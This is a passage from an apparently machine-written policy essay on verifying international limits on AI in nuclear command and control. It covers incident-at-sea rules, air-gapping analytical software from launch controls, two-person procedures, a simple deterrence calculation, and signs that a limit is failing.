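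Rules about behaviour give both sides more to observe. Su and colleagues point to the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. A similar rule could require uncrewed vessels to stay a certain distance from surfaced missile submarines or nuclear bases. Each side's crews could see a breach themselves, at least above water.

An owner can physically separate analytical software from launch controls by putting them on different networks with no cable between them. If launch staff need data, a one-way link can carry it to them without letting anything return. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) calls a similar approach containment, which means limiting how much of a force one compromised part can reach.

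A state's engineers can trace the cables to check that its own systems are separated, but a rival would have to take the state's word for it. Malware can also cross an air gap, as Stuxnet showed, and a person can carry a bad recommendation across it.

**Two-person procedures.** Requiring two people to turn keys protects a government against a launch by a rogue officer or by software acting alone. The government can show visitors the procedure at a training site, but the visitors could not rule out a second way to launch elsewhere.

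According to Torges, leaders have good reason to authenticate orders and contain hacked systems, because both protect their control, but they often resist rules that require a second person to approve their own decisions. Two-person rules for launch crews are therefore fairly safe from political pressure, but an adversary should put less trust in a promise that a leader will always consult someone.

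### Whether an unverified promise is worth having

A former American nuclear command officer writes in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026) that "arms control that cannot be verified is theater". He would limit observable behaviour and ban certain missions rather than try to inspect every line of code. The Biological Weapons Convention gives his view some support, since it has no formal verification and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls it notoriously violated.

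Another criticism is that keeping a promise can still do little good. War on the Rocks warns that preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little about the real risks of unintended launch. Su and colleagues report that some experts consider human-control pledges "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and governance frameworks. Inspectors could not fix this weakness in the Lima statement, because it comes from what the promise covers.

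The opposing view is that states need little checking when a limit also protects them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. According to Su and colleagues, Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He explained that his forces had not fully studied the AI they were introducing even for routine tasks.

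The word "currently" leaves room for a later change of policy, and governments' interests differ. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American arms-control officials, includes the claim that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. If that is right, American restraint is weak evidence of what Russia would do without monitoring.

A simple calculation shows when each position holds. Suppose a government would gain *G* by breaking a limit and lose *L* if caught, and the chance of being caught is *p*. Fear of discovery deters the violation only if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. With the 42 per cent chance in the first inspection example, a government would cheat only if *G* were more than 42 per cent of *L*. With the 2.5 per cent chance for software, *G* would only have to be more than 2.5 per cent of *L*. But if leaders think that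 automating launch would endanger them, *G* is negative and they will comply even if *p* is zero.

These values can change within days if a government comes to expect a disarming strike. A limit on machine launch is therefore likely to hold with little verification in peacetime among states confident of their second-strike capability, and is least dependable in a crisis when a state fears such a strike. A promise about software is still worth having as long as no state plans its defence on the assumption that the other side is keeping it.

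Limits on carriers need more checking, because a state might gain from uncrewed patrols and outsiders can observe at least part of a violation. It would make sense to concentrate inspections on carriers and leave warning and advice to national reviews. States must also be willing to use the inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but by 2021 no state had requested one. An agreement should schedule routine visits so that no state has to accuse another to get an inspection.

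### Signs that a limit is failing

Other governments could watch for these signs:

- An uncrewed aircraft of a nuclear-capable type operates from a base with nuclear weapons storage, or a bomber stays up for longer than any crew has managed.
- Russia tests a Poseidon that waits in the water before starting its run, or a launcher on the seabed.
- In exercises, nuclear forces respond to a simulated warning faster than people could have assessed it and conferred.
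- A government stops answering notifications, cancels a visit or lets the date of its fail-safe review pass.
- Officials begin to describe switching a system on as the human decision to launch.

The owner should watch for two more:

- Duty officers reject fewer simulated false alarms than they did at the last review.
- Staff can no longer do a task in time when reviewers switch off the software.

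Each sign could have an innocent explanation, such as a bomber testing its endurance with a relief crew on board. The agreement should therefore give any party the right to ask about a sign and to receive an answer within, say, ten days. The answer may be false, but other governments can compare it with what they see later.
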